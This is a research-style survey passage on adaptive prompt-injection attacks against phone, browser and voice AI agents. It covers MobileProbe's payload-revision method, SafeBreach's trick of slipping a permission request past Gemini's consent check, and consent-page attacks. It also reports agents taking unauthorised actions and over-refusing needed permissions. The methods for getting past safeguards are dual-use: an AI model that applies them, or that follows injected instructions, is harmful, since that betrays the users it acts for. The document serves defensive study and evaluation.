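Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, against adaptive attackers, with and without software that scans for injections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) says that Haiku largely matched Anthropic's strongest models in these tests. On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The adaptive results alone would not have revealed that difference, so a good fixed test is still useful alongside an adaptive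 one.

### Agents that work through a screen

Most of Haiku's remaining weakness on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks. The gap between graphical and other tasks was much larger for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. A low attack success rate in coding tests is therefore poor evidence that a phone agent is safe.

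Graphical agents don't have to be this vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent meets, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios itself. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent built on the same model might do worse.

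Of the agents in these tests, the browser agent is the most similar to a phone agent, but a phone task can involve several apps, so the agent is less certain to encounter the attack. MobileProbe, an attacker designed for phone agents, has 15 runs to find a screen that the agent will open and a payload that works there.

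## An attacker that follows the agent's path: MobileProbe

An attacker who plants a payload for a phone agent has to guess which screens the agent will open. MobileProbe removes most of the guesswork by letting the agent do the task once. It then picks a screen the agent opened and rewrites the payload for that screen until the agent obeys or 15 live runs have passed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Mobile Probe* and test it on three agents. NDSS, a leading security conference, has accepted the paper for March 2027.

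*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for web agents that also chooses injection points from the agent's own run and revises payloads after failures. It found 44 attacks on four web applications. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes automatically written payloads for phone screens. MobileProbe is more useful for judging fixed tests because its paper reports how often agents missed the payload as well as how often attacks succeeded. Readers can use both figures to estimate how much a fixed test misses because the agent takes another route, and how much because the payload is weak.

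### From an ordinary run to a revised payload

Before running any attacks, Jin and colleagues worked out which screens an outsider could write on. They ran ordinary tasks, collected the screens and grouped them by type, such as an open email or a product page. A person then marked where text from other people normally appears in each app.

To attack a particular errand, MobileProbe first lets the agent attempt it undisturbed. MobileProbe saves each screenshot, the agent's action and its written reasoning, and flags the steps where the agent saw a screen of a known type. If it flags no steps, it drops the errand.

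A language model then rates each flagged screen from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how close the agent's reasoning already is to what the attacker wants. The screen with the highest average becomes the injection point. In the hotel errand, the open booking email would probably score higher than the inbox's message list, because the agent is about to act on details from the email.

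Another model writes payloads for that screen. It combines five persuasion strategies with four presentation styles, leaves out combinations that would look out of place, and draws on payloads that worked on earlier errands. Two further checks discard candidates whose wording or appearance doesn't fit the screen, which reduces the number of live runs.

MobileProbe then tries the remaining payloads on the live agent. After each run, a judging model grades whether the agent ignored the payload, noticed and refused it, followed it partly, or followed it fully. These grades give partial credit, as the scores in Nasr and colleagues' search did. MobileProbe keeps the best payloads, rewrites them based on what the agent did, and stops when a separate check confirms that the attack worked. It stays with the screen it chose at the start, whereas MUZZLE can move to another part of the site after a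 failure. An attacker who combined the two methods might do better than with either alone.

All of this is rehearsal. The content that the attacker finally plants is fixed and can't respond to anything on the victim's phone.

### The 83 cases

The errands come from *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 ordinary tasks in 20 apps. A GPT-5 agent takes 27.8 steps per task on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app. Longer tasks give agents more room to take different routes. The benchmark replaces most commercial services with open-source ones, such as Slack with Mattermost, so that a program can check the database directly to see whether the agent has done the task.

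Jin and colleagues removed the tasks that need outside software tools or a question to the user, which left 117. They then attacked the rest in two ways:

- **Text.** The payload appears in ordinary content, such as an email, a chat message, a post or a product description. There are 44 of these cases.
- **False dialogs.** The user has installed an unofficial copy of an app, and the copy displays a false prompt. There are 39 of these.

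They left out windows drawn over other apps, because these need a special permission, and notifications, which disappear too quickly.

The 83 cases cover 12 apps and 65 of the 117 tasks. The other 52 tasks gave an attacker neither way in, so the success rates below apply only to tasks an attacker could reach, which are not a random sample of what people ask their phones to do.

The attacker has one goal in each case. In 27 cases the goal is to obtain private information, in 28 it is to cause an unauthorised message or change, and in 28 it is to stop the agent from completing the user's task. Forty-seven cases involve several apps.

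One of the three agents is Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Another pairs it with UI-Ins-7B, a small model that finds the exact place to tap. The third is GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model small enough to run on the phone. Without any attack, Gemini alone completed the user's task 54.6% of the time, the pair 56.6%, and GUI-Owl 26.5%.

For text cases, a program inspects the phone afterwards for evidence of the harm, such as a message to the attacker's address. If the attacker's goal was to stop the task, the program checks whether the task failed. A language model also reviews the run, so an agent that tried to obey the attacker but wasn't capable enough to finish can still count as compromised. For false dialogs, the attack succeeds if the agent presses the accept button. Jin and colleagues evaluated each case three times per agent and averaged the results.

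### How often agents missed the payload

Jin and colleagues measured exposure for three ways of choosing the screen for the injection. In one, someone with a security research background tried each task and picked the screen in advance, much as the designer of a fixed benchmark would. In another, MobileProbe chose the screen from a run by an agent built on a different model. The figures are the share of cases in which the agent never encountered the payload.

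| Injection point | Gemini | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance by an expert | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Chosen by MobileProbe from another agent's run | 12.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Chosen by MobileProbe from the same agent's run | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Of the 83 cases, Gemini's 13.3% is 11 and GUI-Owl's 22.9% is 19. A fixed benchmark that did not record exposure would inflate GUI-Owl's results the most, even though GUI-Owl completed the fewest tasks. The overall rates in MobileWorldSafety made MAI-UI look better than it was in the same way.

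An attacker gains little by studying an agent other than the target. For Gemini, the injection points taken from GUI-Owl's runs were barely better than the expert's. Even when the runs came from the target agent, it missed the payload in three to five cases, because an agent doesn't always take the same route. Jin and colleagues suggest recording several ordinary runs before choosing a screen for the payload.

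The expert could also have missed fewer agents with a fixed test by putting the payload on two or three likely screens. The 13.3% is therefore the result of using one fixed injection point per case, and a fixed test with more injection points might have a lower figure.

### Which payloads worked

To compare payloads fairly, Jin and colleagues gave every method the injection points that MobileProbe had chosen. The reused templates came from AgentHazard and GhostEI-Bench. Genesis, built for web agents, and PAIR, built for chatbots, are earlier automated attackers that the team adapted to phones.

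| Method | Revises payload after live runs? | Gemini, text | Gemini, dialogs | Gemini, all | Gemini with UI-Ins, all | GUI-Owl, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused templates | No | 10.6% | 2.6% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One payload written by a language model | No | 7.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Adapted Genesis | Yes, up to 15 | 25.8% | 57.3% | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| Adapted PAIR | Yes, up to 15 | 53.8% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
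| MobileProbe | Yes, up to 15 | 81.8% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Gemini is about five times as safe as GUI-Owl when tested with the reused templates, but the two are equally vulnerable to MobileProbe. GUI-Owl often followed payloads that had little to do with its task, while Gemini usually ignored them until the attacker had rewritten them. This difference matters a good deal if the attacker has only one try, but hardly at all if he can practice beforehand.

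Revision contributes by far the most to MobileProbe's success. Without any revision, its success rate against Gemini dropped from 85.1% to 28.5%, compared with 63.9% without the early filtering of weak candidates and 76.3% without the four-level grading. Filtering and grading also help the attacker make good use of a limited number of live runs. The average number of runs rose from 7.9 to 12.8 without filtering and to 11.4 without grading.

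An earlier experiment also suggests that attackers should focus on wording. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the position, size and colour of pop-ups while keeping the text the same, and attack success rates varied by up to 6.1 percentage points for one model and 11.7 for another. Rewriting the text instead raised the rates from 16.2% to 68.4% and from 23.6% to 61.4%. Both models are now old, and the tests used single screens from copies of websites.

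### How much of the gap comes from exposure

An attack through content on the screen needs the agent to meet the payload and then to act on it. If $e$ is the exposure rate and $s$ the success rate among exposed runs, then approximately

$$\text{ASR} = e \times s$$

For Gemini, MobileProbe's exposure rate is $1 - 0.048 = 0.952$, so $s$ is $0.851 / 0.952$, or about 0.894. At the expert's injection points, the exposure rate was 86.7%. If the same payloads had worked equally well there, the attack success rate would have been $0.867 \times 0.894$, or about 77.5%. Better exposure therefore accounts for roughly 8 of the 85 percentage points.

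This table shows the same calculation for the other agents and for the reused templates. The rows for the expert's injection points are estimates, and Jin and colleagues measured the rest.

| Injection point and payload | Gemini | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's point, reused template (estimate) | 6.2% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
| MobileProbe's point, reused template | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
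| Expert's point, MobileProbe's payload (estimate) | 77.5% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| MobileProbe's point and payload | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

For Gemini, changing the payload adds over 70 points whichever injection point the attacker uses. Changing the injection point adds less than one point with the weak payload and about eight with the strong one, because encountering a payload does no harm if the agent ignores it. Changing the injection point matters more for GUI-Owl, where it adds about 15 points with the strong payload.

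These estimates are rough. The expert may have chosen screens where the agent was doing something less consequential. If so, MobileProbe's payloads would have worked less well there, and the 77.5% is too high. The miss rates and success rates may also come from different runs, and a task can fail for unrelated reasons even if the payload never appears. But Gemini missed the expert's payload in 13.3% of cases, so perfect exposure could have added at most 13.3 points, a limit that doesn't depend on most of these assumptions.

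In Jin and colleagues' results, payload quality explains much more of the gap than agents' failure to reach the payload does. Their paper opens with that failure, and they are right that it makes weak agents look safer than they are.

### Adding to a task and blocking it

Attacks that added something to the user's task succeeded more often than attacks meant to prevent it. These are MobileProbe's success rates by goal:

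| Attacker's goal | Gemini | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain private information | 88.9% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Cause an unauthorised message or change | 91.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Stop the user's task | 75.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that blocking the task contradicts the user's instruction, while an extra step doesn't. An agent that has just answered an email as asked can also send the meeting time to a stranger, and nothing in the request told it not to. (Whether an extra step can look as if the user had permitted it is a separate problem of authorisation.)

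Two studies of web agents found similar results. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) reports that attempts to interrupt a task had little effect, while instructions hidden in fine print succeeded 67% to 74% of the time against three of the agents. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), payloads that fit the user's task worked better than blunt ones, both when the user wanted an opinion (94.7% vs. 70.7%) and when the user wanted a fact (18.7% vs. 0%).

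AgentHazard seems to show the opposite. With its hardest payloads, Liu and colleagues got agents to end the task early in 43.1% of cases, to tap something they shouldn't in 34.9%, and to leave the app in only 8.5%. But the payloads for ending a task typically gave the agent false information, for instance that the task was already complete. An agent that believes this can stop without disobeying the user. The two results are consistent if agents resist content that openly contradicts the user but are much less suspicious of content that misinforms them about the task.

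The evidence from MobileProbe is only suggestive. For Gemini, the difference between the 28 blocking cases and the other 55 is about 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 33 if each case is treated as one observation. The difference is in the same direction for all three agents, but they faced the same cases and two use the same main model. The labels are also debatable. One attack that Jin and colleagues class as blocking gets the agent to order two packs of temporary tattoos instead of one, which looks to me like an unauthorised change.

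Attacks succeeded more often on errands that involved several apps than on errands within one app (90.8% versus 77.8% for Gemini, and 92.2% versus 75.9% for GUI-Owl). Jin and colleagues think that frequent switching between apps makes agents less careful about what they read. The difference may also arise because longer errands give MobileProbe more screens to choose from.

A user may not notice an attack that adds an action to the task. For tasks that an agent could complete without interference, Jin and colleagues examined the successful attacks that weren't meant to block the task. Gemini still completed the user's task in 68.1% of these attacks, Gemini with UI-Ins in 65.4% and GUI-Owl in 46.4%. Attacks on more capable agents may therefore be harder to notice, because these agents are more likely to complete both the user's task and the attacker's. The percentages may understate how often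 attacks leave the task unharmed, since an agent that completed a task once might have failed the next time even without an attack.

The paper claims that MobileProbe's attacks interfere with the task much less than those of the other methods. That holds for the two Gemini agents, but on GUI-Owl the adapted PAIR scored 46.3%, practically the same as MobileProbe. The templates' score of 0% against Gemini is very weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that only about two of their successful attacks came on errands that Gemini could otherwise complete.

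### Doubts about the comparison

The reused templates are a poor stand-in for a fixed benchmark. Their designers wrote them for particular apps and tasks, and Jin and colleagues moved them to new ones, changing only details such as names. AgentHazard's middle grade of template, apparently the one they reused, misled agents 24.8% of the time in its original setting, compared with 10.6% for Gemini in MobileProbe's text cases. In GhostEI-Bench, Chen and colleagues recorded full success in 24.6% of all cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its templates achieved 2.6% in MobileProbe. Some of the drop may come from newer models, as GPT-5's figure in GhostEI-Bench was already only 5.5%. But a fixed test with payloads that a skilled person wrote for these 83 cases would surely have done better than 6.8%, and the paper doesn't include one.

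Two other results limit how much this matters. Payloads that a language model tailored to the errand and the screen, but wrote in one go, succeeded against Gemini only 8.0% of the time. MobileProbe's own payloads reached 28.5% without revision. Even if we generously assume that a well-made fixed test would reach 28.5%, the gap is still more than 50 points.

Some of that gap comes from the number of tries. The templates got one payload per case, while MobileProbe could make up to 15 runs, stopping at its first success. A payload that worked 12% of the time in every case would succeed at least once in 15 independent runs about 85% of the time, without any learning. The extra tries can't explain the whole gap, because PAIR had the same budget and reached only 56.6%. But Jin and colleagues don't specify whether their three evaluations replayed the winning payload or repeated the whole search,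 so it's unclear how reliable the winning payloads are. If they repeated the search, the 85.1% is the chance that a rehearsal finds a payload that works once, and the attack on the actual victim could succeed less often. The team sensibly keeps the payloads private, so outsiders can't replay them.

The false dialogs raise the average, and a single tap on one counts as complete success. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites a finding from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, that agents begin to follow planted instructions far more often than they finish what the attacker wanted. A tap on "accept" may itself be the harm if it grants a permission, but several steps remain if the attacker wants a contract code sent to his account. The dialogs also require the victim to have installed a doctored app. The text results, 81.8%, 78.0% and 78.8%, are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only publish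 content.

Even some text cases require access that a stranger doesn't have. In one of the paper's examples, the payload is a passage in the email that the user wants answered. Only the sender could have put it there, so the attacker would have to be someone the user already corresponds with, or someone who has taken over that person's account. A seller can put a payload in his own product description without such access.

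Gemini failed 45% of the errands without any attack, so the rule for blocking attacks could have counted some of them as successes whatever the payload contained. This probably didn't happen often, because the payloads written in one go succeeded in only about three of Gemini's 44 text cases. A control run with harmless text in place of the payload would have shown how often it did. MobileProbe also succeeded more often on errands the agent couldn't complete even without an attack (90.3% for Gemini, against about 81% on the rest). Jin and colleagues suggest that a struggling agent is easier to steer, but the scoring may explain part of the difference.

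Jin and colleagues tested the agents without any added defence, so there was no detector, separate check on actions or confirmation by the user, although Google's own product is meant to ask before it sends a message. A confirmation step might have caught some of the attacks. Ten ordinary smartphone users, who didn't know they were looking at attacks, rated 20 successful payloads from 1 to 5. They rated the content as visually convincing (4.3 for text and 4.7 for dialogs), but the requested actions as less plausible (3.2 and 3.4). However, the retests of published defences give little reason to expect that a detector alone would hold up once the attacker had rehearsed against it too.

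MobileProbe's most generous assumption is that the attacker can rehearse by running the victim's agent on the victim's exact errand, with the same messages in the mailbox, and reading the agent's reasoning. An outsider rehearsing on his own phone would know neither the exact request nor what else is in the mailbox. The 85.1% is therefore evidence about $V$ but shows little about $W$, the ceiling for an attacker who uses one payload for everybody.

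EVA, by Lu and colleagues, suggests that less exact rehearsal can still help an attacker a lot. The system extracts general rules from attacks that worked in practice runs, then writes payloads for new screens without seeing the user's instruction or getting any feedback. Its average success rates ranged from 59% to 85% across five agents. The attacks were pop-ups on copies of four websites, and a single click counted as success. Nobody has yet shown that rules learned this way would work in ordinary messages on a phone, where the agent may need more than 20 further steps to complete what the attacker wants.

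## Approvals the user did not mean to give

The agents that MobileProbe attacked could act without asking for approval. Commercial products usually ask before a sensitive step, which should stop many attacks if users know what they are agreeing to. But in 2025 a researcher at SafeBreach, a security company, got Google's Gemini assistant to open a motorised window after the user answered "yes" to a harmless, unrelated question.

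Two experiments published in 2026 studied approvals that the agent gives by itself. One tested whether agents grant apps more access than a task needs, and the other tested whether a note on a web page can get an agent to approve an outsider's request. All three cases involve authorisation ambiguity. The agent, or the software around it, has to work out what the user permitted, partly from evidence that comes from somebody else.

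### The Gemini notification flaw

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a flaw in Gemini's voice assistant on Android, which can read notifications aloud. The assistant calls built-in functions rather than tapping through the screen, but like a phone agent, it reads text from strangers and acts on the user's behalf. Anyone who could trigger a notification, through WhatsApp, Slack or a text message, could send the assistant a payload.

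SafeBreach had previously attacked Gemini through calendar invitations containing instructions to wait until the user next said something ordinary, and then act. Google added a defence against such delayed instructions. When SafeBreach's researcher tried the old method again, Gemini refused every time, so a fixed test that replayed the earlier attack would have given the new defence a perfect score.

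The researcher went on to find out what Gemini would still accept. The window opened if the user asked for it. It also opened if Gemini asked whether to open it and the user said yes. The researcher inferred that Google's software compared the user's last words with Gemini's last reply, to see whether a bare "yes" made sense as permission. (This is a deduction from outside, not Google's own account of its defence.)

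To satisfy that check, the new attack's payload made Gemini ask two questions in one reply, a harmless one that the user noticed and a request for permission that the user didn't. When the user answered the harmless question, the software treated the answer as consent to the hidden request. Voice made this easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, and people who have messages read to them are often driving or busy and don't look at the screen.

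In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the assistant opened windows, joined a video call with the victim's camera on, stored a false fact in its long-term memory, and scheduled a daily task to read the victim's recent messages. The last two had never worked with the older method, and SafeBreach suspected that Google guarded lasting changes more strictly. If so, an agreement that the user hadn't knowingly given was enough to get past the stricter checks too.

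SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that it had stopped the methods in the report by improving its content classifier, which screens text for attacks. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users didn't need to update an app. Users who are still worried can stop Gemini from reading notifications (The Hacker News, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

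SafeBreach published demonstrations without success rates, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. Its report describes no attempts against the repaired version. Detectors did badly when researchers retested published defences with adaptive attacks, so a better classifier may not stay effective. Changing the consent check so that a "yes" counts only towards a question the user certainly heard might work for longer.

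### Permissions that the task does not need

An agent can also give away access without anyone deceiving it. Android apps ask for permission to use contacts, location or the microphone, and the agent must either answer the request or leave it to the user. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested how four models respond.

The researchers took 67 everyday tasks in five apps: a calendar, a clock, a contact list, a music player called PiMusic, and Zoom. At the third step of each task, their software showed a dialog in which an app requested a permission and usually gave a reason. Every model attempted each task four times, for 1,072 trials in all. The permission was necessary for the task in one attempt, and in the others it was a minor convenience, irrelevant, or both unnecessary and sensitive. For example, while the agent was setting an alarm, the clock app might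 ask for microphone access so the user could silence alarms by voice.

The agents' standing instructions didn't mention permissions. In further runs, the researchers added either a brief reminder to check whether the task required the permission, or a longer procedure that ended with refusing the permission unless it was strictly necessary.

| Model | Unneeded granted, no guidance | Unneeded, reminder | Unneeded, procedure | Needed granted, no guidance | Needed, reminder | Needed, procedure |
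|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The procedure almost eliminated unneeded grants, but the agents then withheld many permissions that the tasks did need. Gemini granted all of the needed permissions without guidance, but fewer than a third with the procedure. These refusals can cause harm that a count of unneeded grants doesn't measure. For example, an alarm that can't send notifications may never alert anyone. The brief reminder was a better tradeoff for Gemini and Qwen, which kept nearly all their useful grants, but GPT-5 lost about half of its useful grants.

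Two smaller experiments are more relevant to an attacker, because they changed the context and kept the request the same. In one, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts, saying it needed them for sharing playlists, which made no sense for a calendar. Agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials when working on a music task and in 43 of 56 when working on a calendar task. In the other, the agent always had a calendar task, and only the name of the app making the request changed. Agents granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from the calendar and never when it came from the music player. During a music task the app's name mattered much less, with 9 grants out of 32 for the calendar and 12 for the music player.

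The agents seem to have relied heavily on whether a request fitted what they were doing, and much less on the reason given. But the zero for the music player makes their judgement look better than it was. They explicitly refused in only 17 of those 32 trials, and in the other 15 they left the screen or tapped something invalid. The study counts all of these as not granting, which mixes caution with failure to act. Counting harmless outcomes in PhoneSafety has the same problem.

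The study used artificial dialogs and a single agent framework, and nobody in it was trying to exploit the agents. A dishonest app maker could choose when to request access and what reason to give. The results suggest that the app maker would do better to ask while the agent is busy in that app, but the study didn't test this attack. An app maker also has more control than an attacker who can only publish text.

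People can't always tell whether a task needs a permission either. Three outside experts judged the 24 dialogs without seeing the models' answers, and any two of them agreed on whether to allow a request 95.8% of the time. They disagreed over whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone function, which depends on whether the user means to call that person.

### An agent at the consent page

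An attacker can try to get into someone's online account by sending the owner to a genuine consent page and hoping they press the approval button. An agent working in the owner's signed-in browser can press the button instead. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Md Imran Hossen tests whether text on another page can alone make the agent press it.

He built two situations. In one, the user asks the agent to summarise a status page. A note on the page presents an outside app's request for access to the user's account as something to deal with first, and links to the consent page. The user asked only for a summary, so the agent is not authorised to approve the request.

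In the other, less clear-cut situation, the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide lists, and the guide gives a web address where the service will send the account's billing events from then on. The user delegated the setup in general but never chose where the billing data should go.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in all 73 runs against agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents approved access in 53 runs and registered the attacker's address in the other 20. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, no agent attempted either action in 92 runs. This is a weak control for the consent page, because the harmless version also removed the link to that page. The harmless version of the setup guide kept its link, and the agents made no attempt in 20 runs.

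These rates depend on the wording. On an earlier version of the pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The agents also read the pages as text rather than as screenshots, and the test service never required a new login before an approval.

#### An instruction to the model

Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written policy. It stated that only the user's task could authorise access, that text on a page could not extend this permission, and that the agent should refuse unrelated approvals. Seven of 10 attacks on the consent page still succeeded.

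The same policy had worked far better on the earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version labelled the parties by role in its addresses and page code, marked the attacker's note as untrusted, and used the standard wording of consent screens. The later version removed such cues. Without the policy, all 10 attacks succeeded on both versions.

| Pages | No defence | Written policy | Check at the service |
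|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by role | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Neutral | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The samples are small, but a gap at least as wide as 1 against 7 would appear by chance only about one time in 50. Several features changed together, so the experiment can't show which cue helped the model. An evaluator who had used only the labelled pages would have concluded that a paragraph of instructions prevents most of these attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to mark his own text as untrusted. Real consent pages do use the standard vocabulary, however, so the success rate on them might fall between the two rates.

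#### A check at the service

The last column of the table comes from a check that doesn't depend on the model. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises. The list names the outside app and the account for access requests, and gives the exact web address for the setup task. The service then rejects any request that isn't on the list.

Across both situations, the agents sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service rejected it each time. The service had to reject these requests because the list was empty in the attack runs. In 73 other runs the user had named the action, and every one of those actions went through. The attacker steered the agents just as often with the check as without it, so the protection did not depend on the model's judgement.

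In a harder case, the user authorised access to one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

This design treats a vague instruction as no permission. If the user says only to complete the listed setup tasks, the service rejects the address in the guide even when it is legitimate, and the user has to repeat the request and include the address. The experiment can't show how often this would annoy people, because every address in its guides belonged to the attacker.

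The program that wrote the list in the experiment recognised only two forms of request and returned an empty list for everything else. A system that accepted ordinary speech would sometimes misinterpret it. But it would interpret the request before the agent had read anything a stranger wrote, so an attacker could not influence the interpretation.

Phone agents also face a practical obstacle, because each service would have to know that an agent was acting and receive the list through a channel that page content can't reach. An errand across several apps would need this from every app. A monitor on the phone, such as the one Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't need the services' cooperation.

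### How unclear permission helps an attacker

These cases fit a more general argument about authorisation ambiguity, which has four steps:

1. The agent infers what it may do from the user's instruction and the context.
2. An attacker can write part of that context.
3. If the attacker gets feedback, he can search for a context in which the agent believes that the action he wants is permitted.
4. A fixed test contains only a few contexts, so it can miss the ones that such a search would find.

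There is good evidence that agents infer permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that they have to, because a request to summarise a report and send it expresses a goal but doesn't list the permitted operations, recipients or time limits, so the model fills them in. The permission dialogs show this in practice, since agents answered the same permission request very differently depending on the task.

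For many errands, an attacker can almost certainly write part of the context. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls a task context-dependent when the correct next action depends on what the agent finds along the way. The hotel errand is one such task, and the sender of the booking email decides what the agent finds. In the Gemini case, the attacker also influenced what the assistant said, which the software then used as evidence of the user's consent.

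The best evidence for the search comes from email rather than phones. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary of messages. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply anyway. After each failure, the attacking model received an analysis of how the assistant had understood the claimed permission, then tried again. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while emails not adapted to the assistant succeeded in one scenario (0.67%).

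The most common successful method was to make it look as though the user had already agreed. When a broad claim of permission failed, the attacking model narrowed it until it matched the particular action. An attacker therefore only needs to convince the agent that the user approved a single action, and this narrower claim may be easier to believe.

Feedback explains only part of the jump from 0.67% to 96.7%. The attacking model knew the assistant's standing instructions, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. It also had up to 45 tries per scenario, in three separate series of 15. The experiment doesn't show how much the attacker gained from feedback and how much from repeated tries.

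Like some of the attacks in Gray Swan's competition, the successful emails worked on other models without further changes. They did best against Gemini 3 Pro, where 92.6% succeeded, and nearly as well against GPT-5.2 (89.3%), but GPT-5.4 was harder to fool (63.3%).

Several results support the view that fixed tests can miss dangerous contexts. Google's defence stopped every replay of SafeBreach's old method but failed against the new one. The written policy for Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on one set of pages and badly on another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar contrast when they tested the standard version of Llama 3.3 and a version trained to resist injections. Neither version sent an unauthorised email in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier contest, but when emails claimed an authority the user hadn't given, the standard version sent a reply 54.0%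 of the time and the trained version 88.2%.

The agents had different instructions in those two tests, which may explain some of the difference. Both versions also replied about as often to emails that claimed no special authority (49.8% and 85.1%) as to emails that did, which suggests that much of the failure came from a general tendency to reply. Still, the contest results alone would have made both versions look secure.

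The most important claim here, that an adaptive search would succeed against a phone agent in ambiguous situations, is still an inference. So is any estimate of how far its result would exceed a fixed score. Tang and colleagues varied the authorisation protocol in PhoneSafety without adding an attacker, and no published adaptive search over similar ambiguous phone cases has turned up. The closest fixed test is AmPermBench, which uses deliberately ambiguous prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench's finding that automated permission systems missed some cases in which an agent exceeded its authority.

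Someone could build the missing experiment from PhoneSafety's cases of implicit authorisation by letting an attacker rewrite only the on-screen text that a stranger could have written. In ambiguous cases, people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong, and a search that maximises "unsafe" labels would favour those cases. A high score might then mean only that the attacker had found weak spots in the scoring protocol. To avoid most of this problem, the experiment could count an attack as successful only if the action is unauthorised under both a strict and a lenient protocol.

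### Asking when in doubt

A natural reply is that an agent that isn't sure should ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason to take this seriously. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. In one case the claim is true, and in another the sender invented it. If the agent sees the same thing in both cases and can't check, it must act with the same probability $q$ in both. Then

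$$P(\text{pays the false claim}) + P(\text{blocks the true claim}) = q + (1 - q) = 1$$

so more caution only exchanges one error for the other. The proof doesn't establish that an agent will always face such pairs, since that depends on what it can verify. A question to the user is one way to verify, because the user may know whether the approval happened.

Users can also say in advance which actions need their approval. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's message asked for an internal job that the user had authorised and an email to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. This is encouraging, but nobody in that test was trying to get around the rule.

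Approval requests take the user's time and attention, and there is little data on how much of either phone users would accept giving. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a tension between user effort and security. Some systems reduce the effort by reusing an earlier answer, but in one evaluation with simulated users, a rule that suited the first case didn't always suit a later one.

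Frequent approval requests can also make users less careful. *"Allow" to Achieve* cites older research in which people granted apps excessive permissions partly out of habit, and field studies that found the same kind of fatigue with browser warnings among millions of users. If an agent asks about every message and shared file, its user will probably learn to say yes without reading, and an attacker benefits from that habit without having to create it.

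In the safety part of PhoneHarness, Li and colleagues sort tasks into those the agent may do without asking, those that need confirmation first, and those it should refuse or hand back to the user. Their test also checks whether the agent acted before the user answered, or changed something after saying it wouldn't. Sorting by task reduces the number of questions, but a hostile message can change what a task involves after it has started. Copying a hotel address from an email into a calendar would presumably need no confirmation. If the email persuades the agent that forwarding the itinerary is part of the task, the agent has to recognise that this is a new action and ask the user before doing it.

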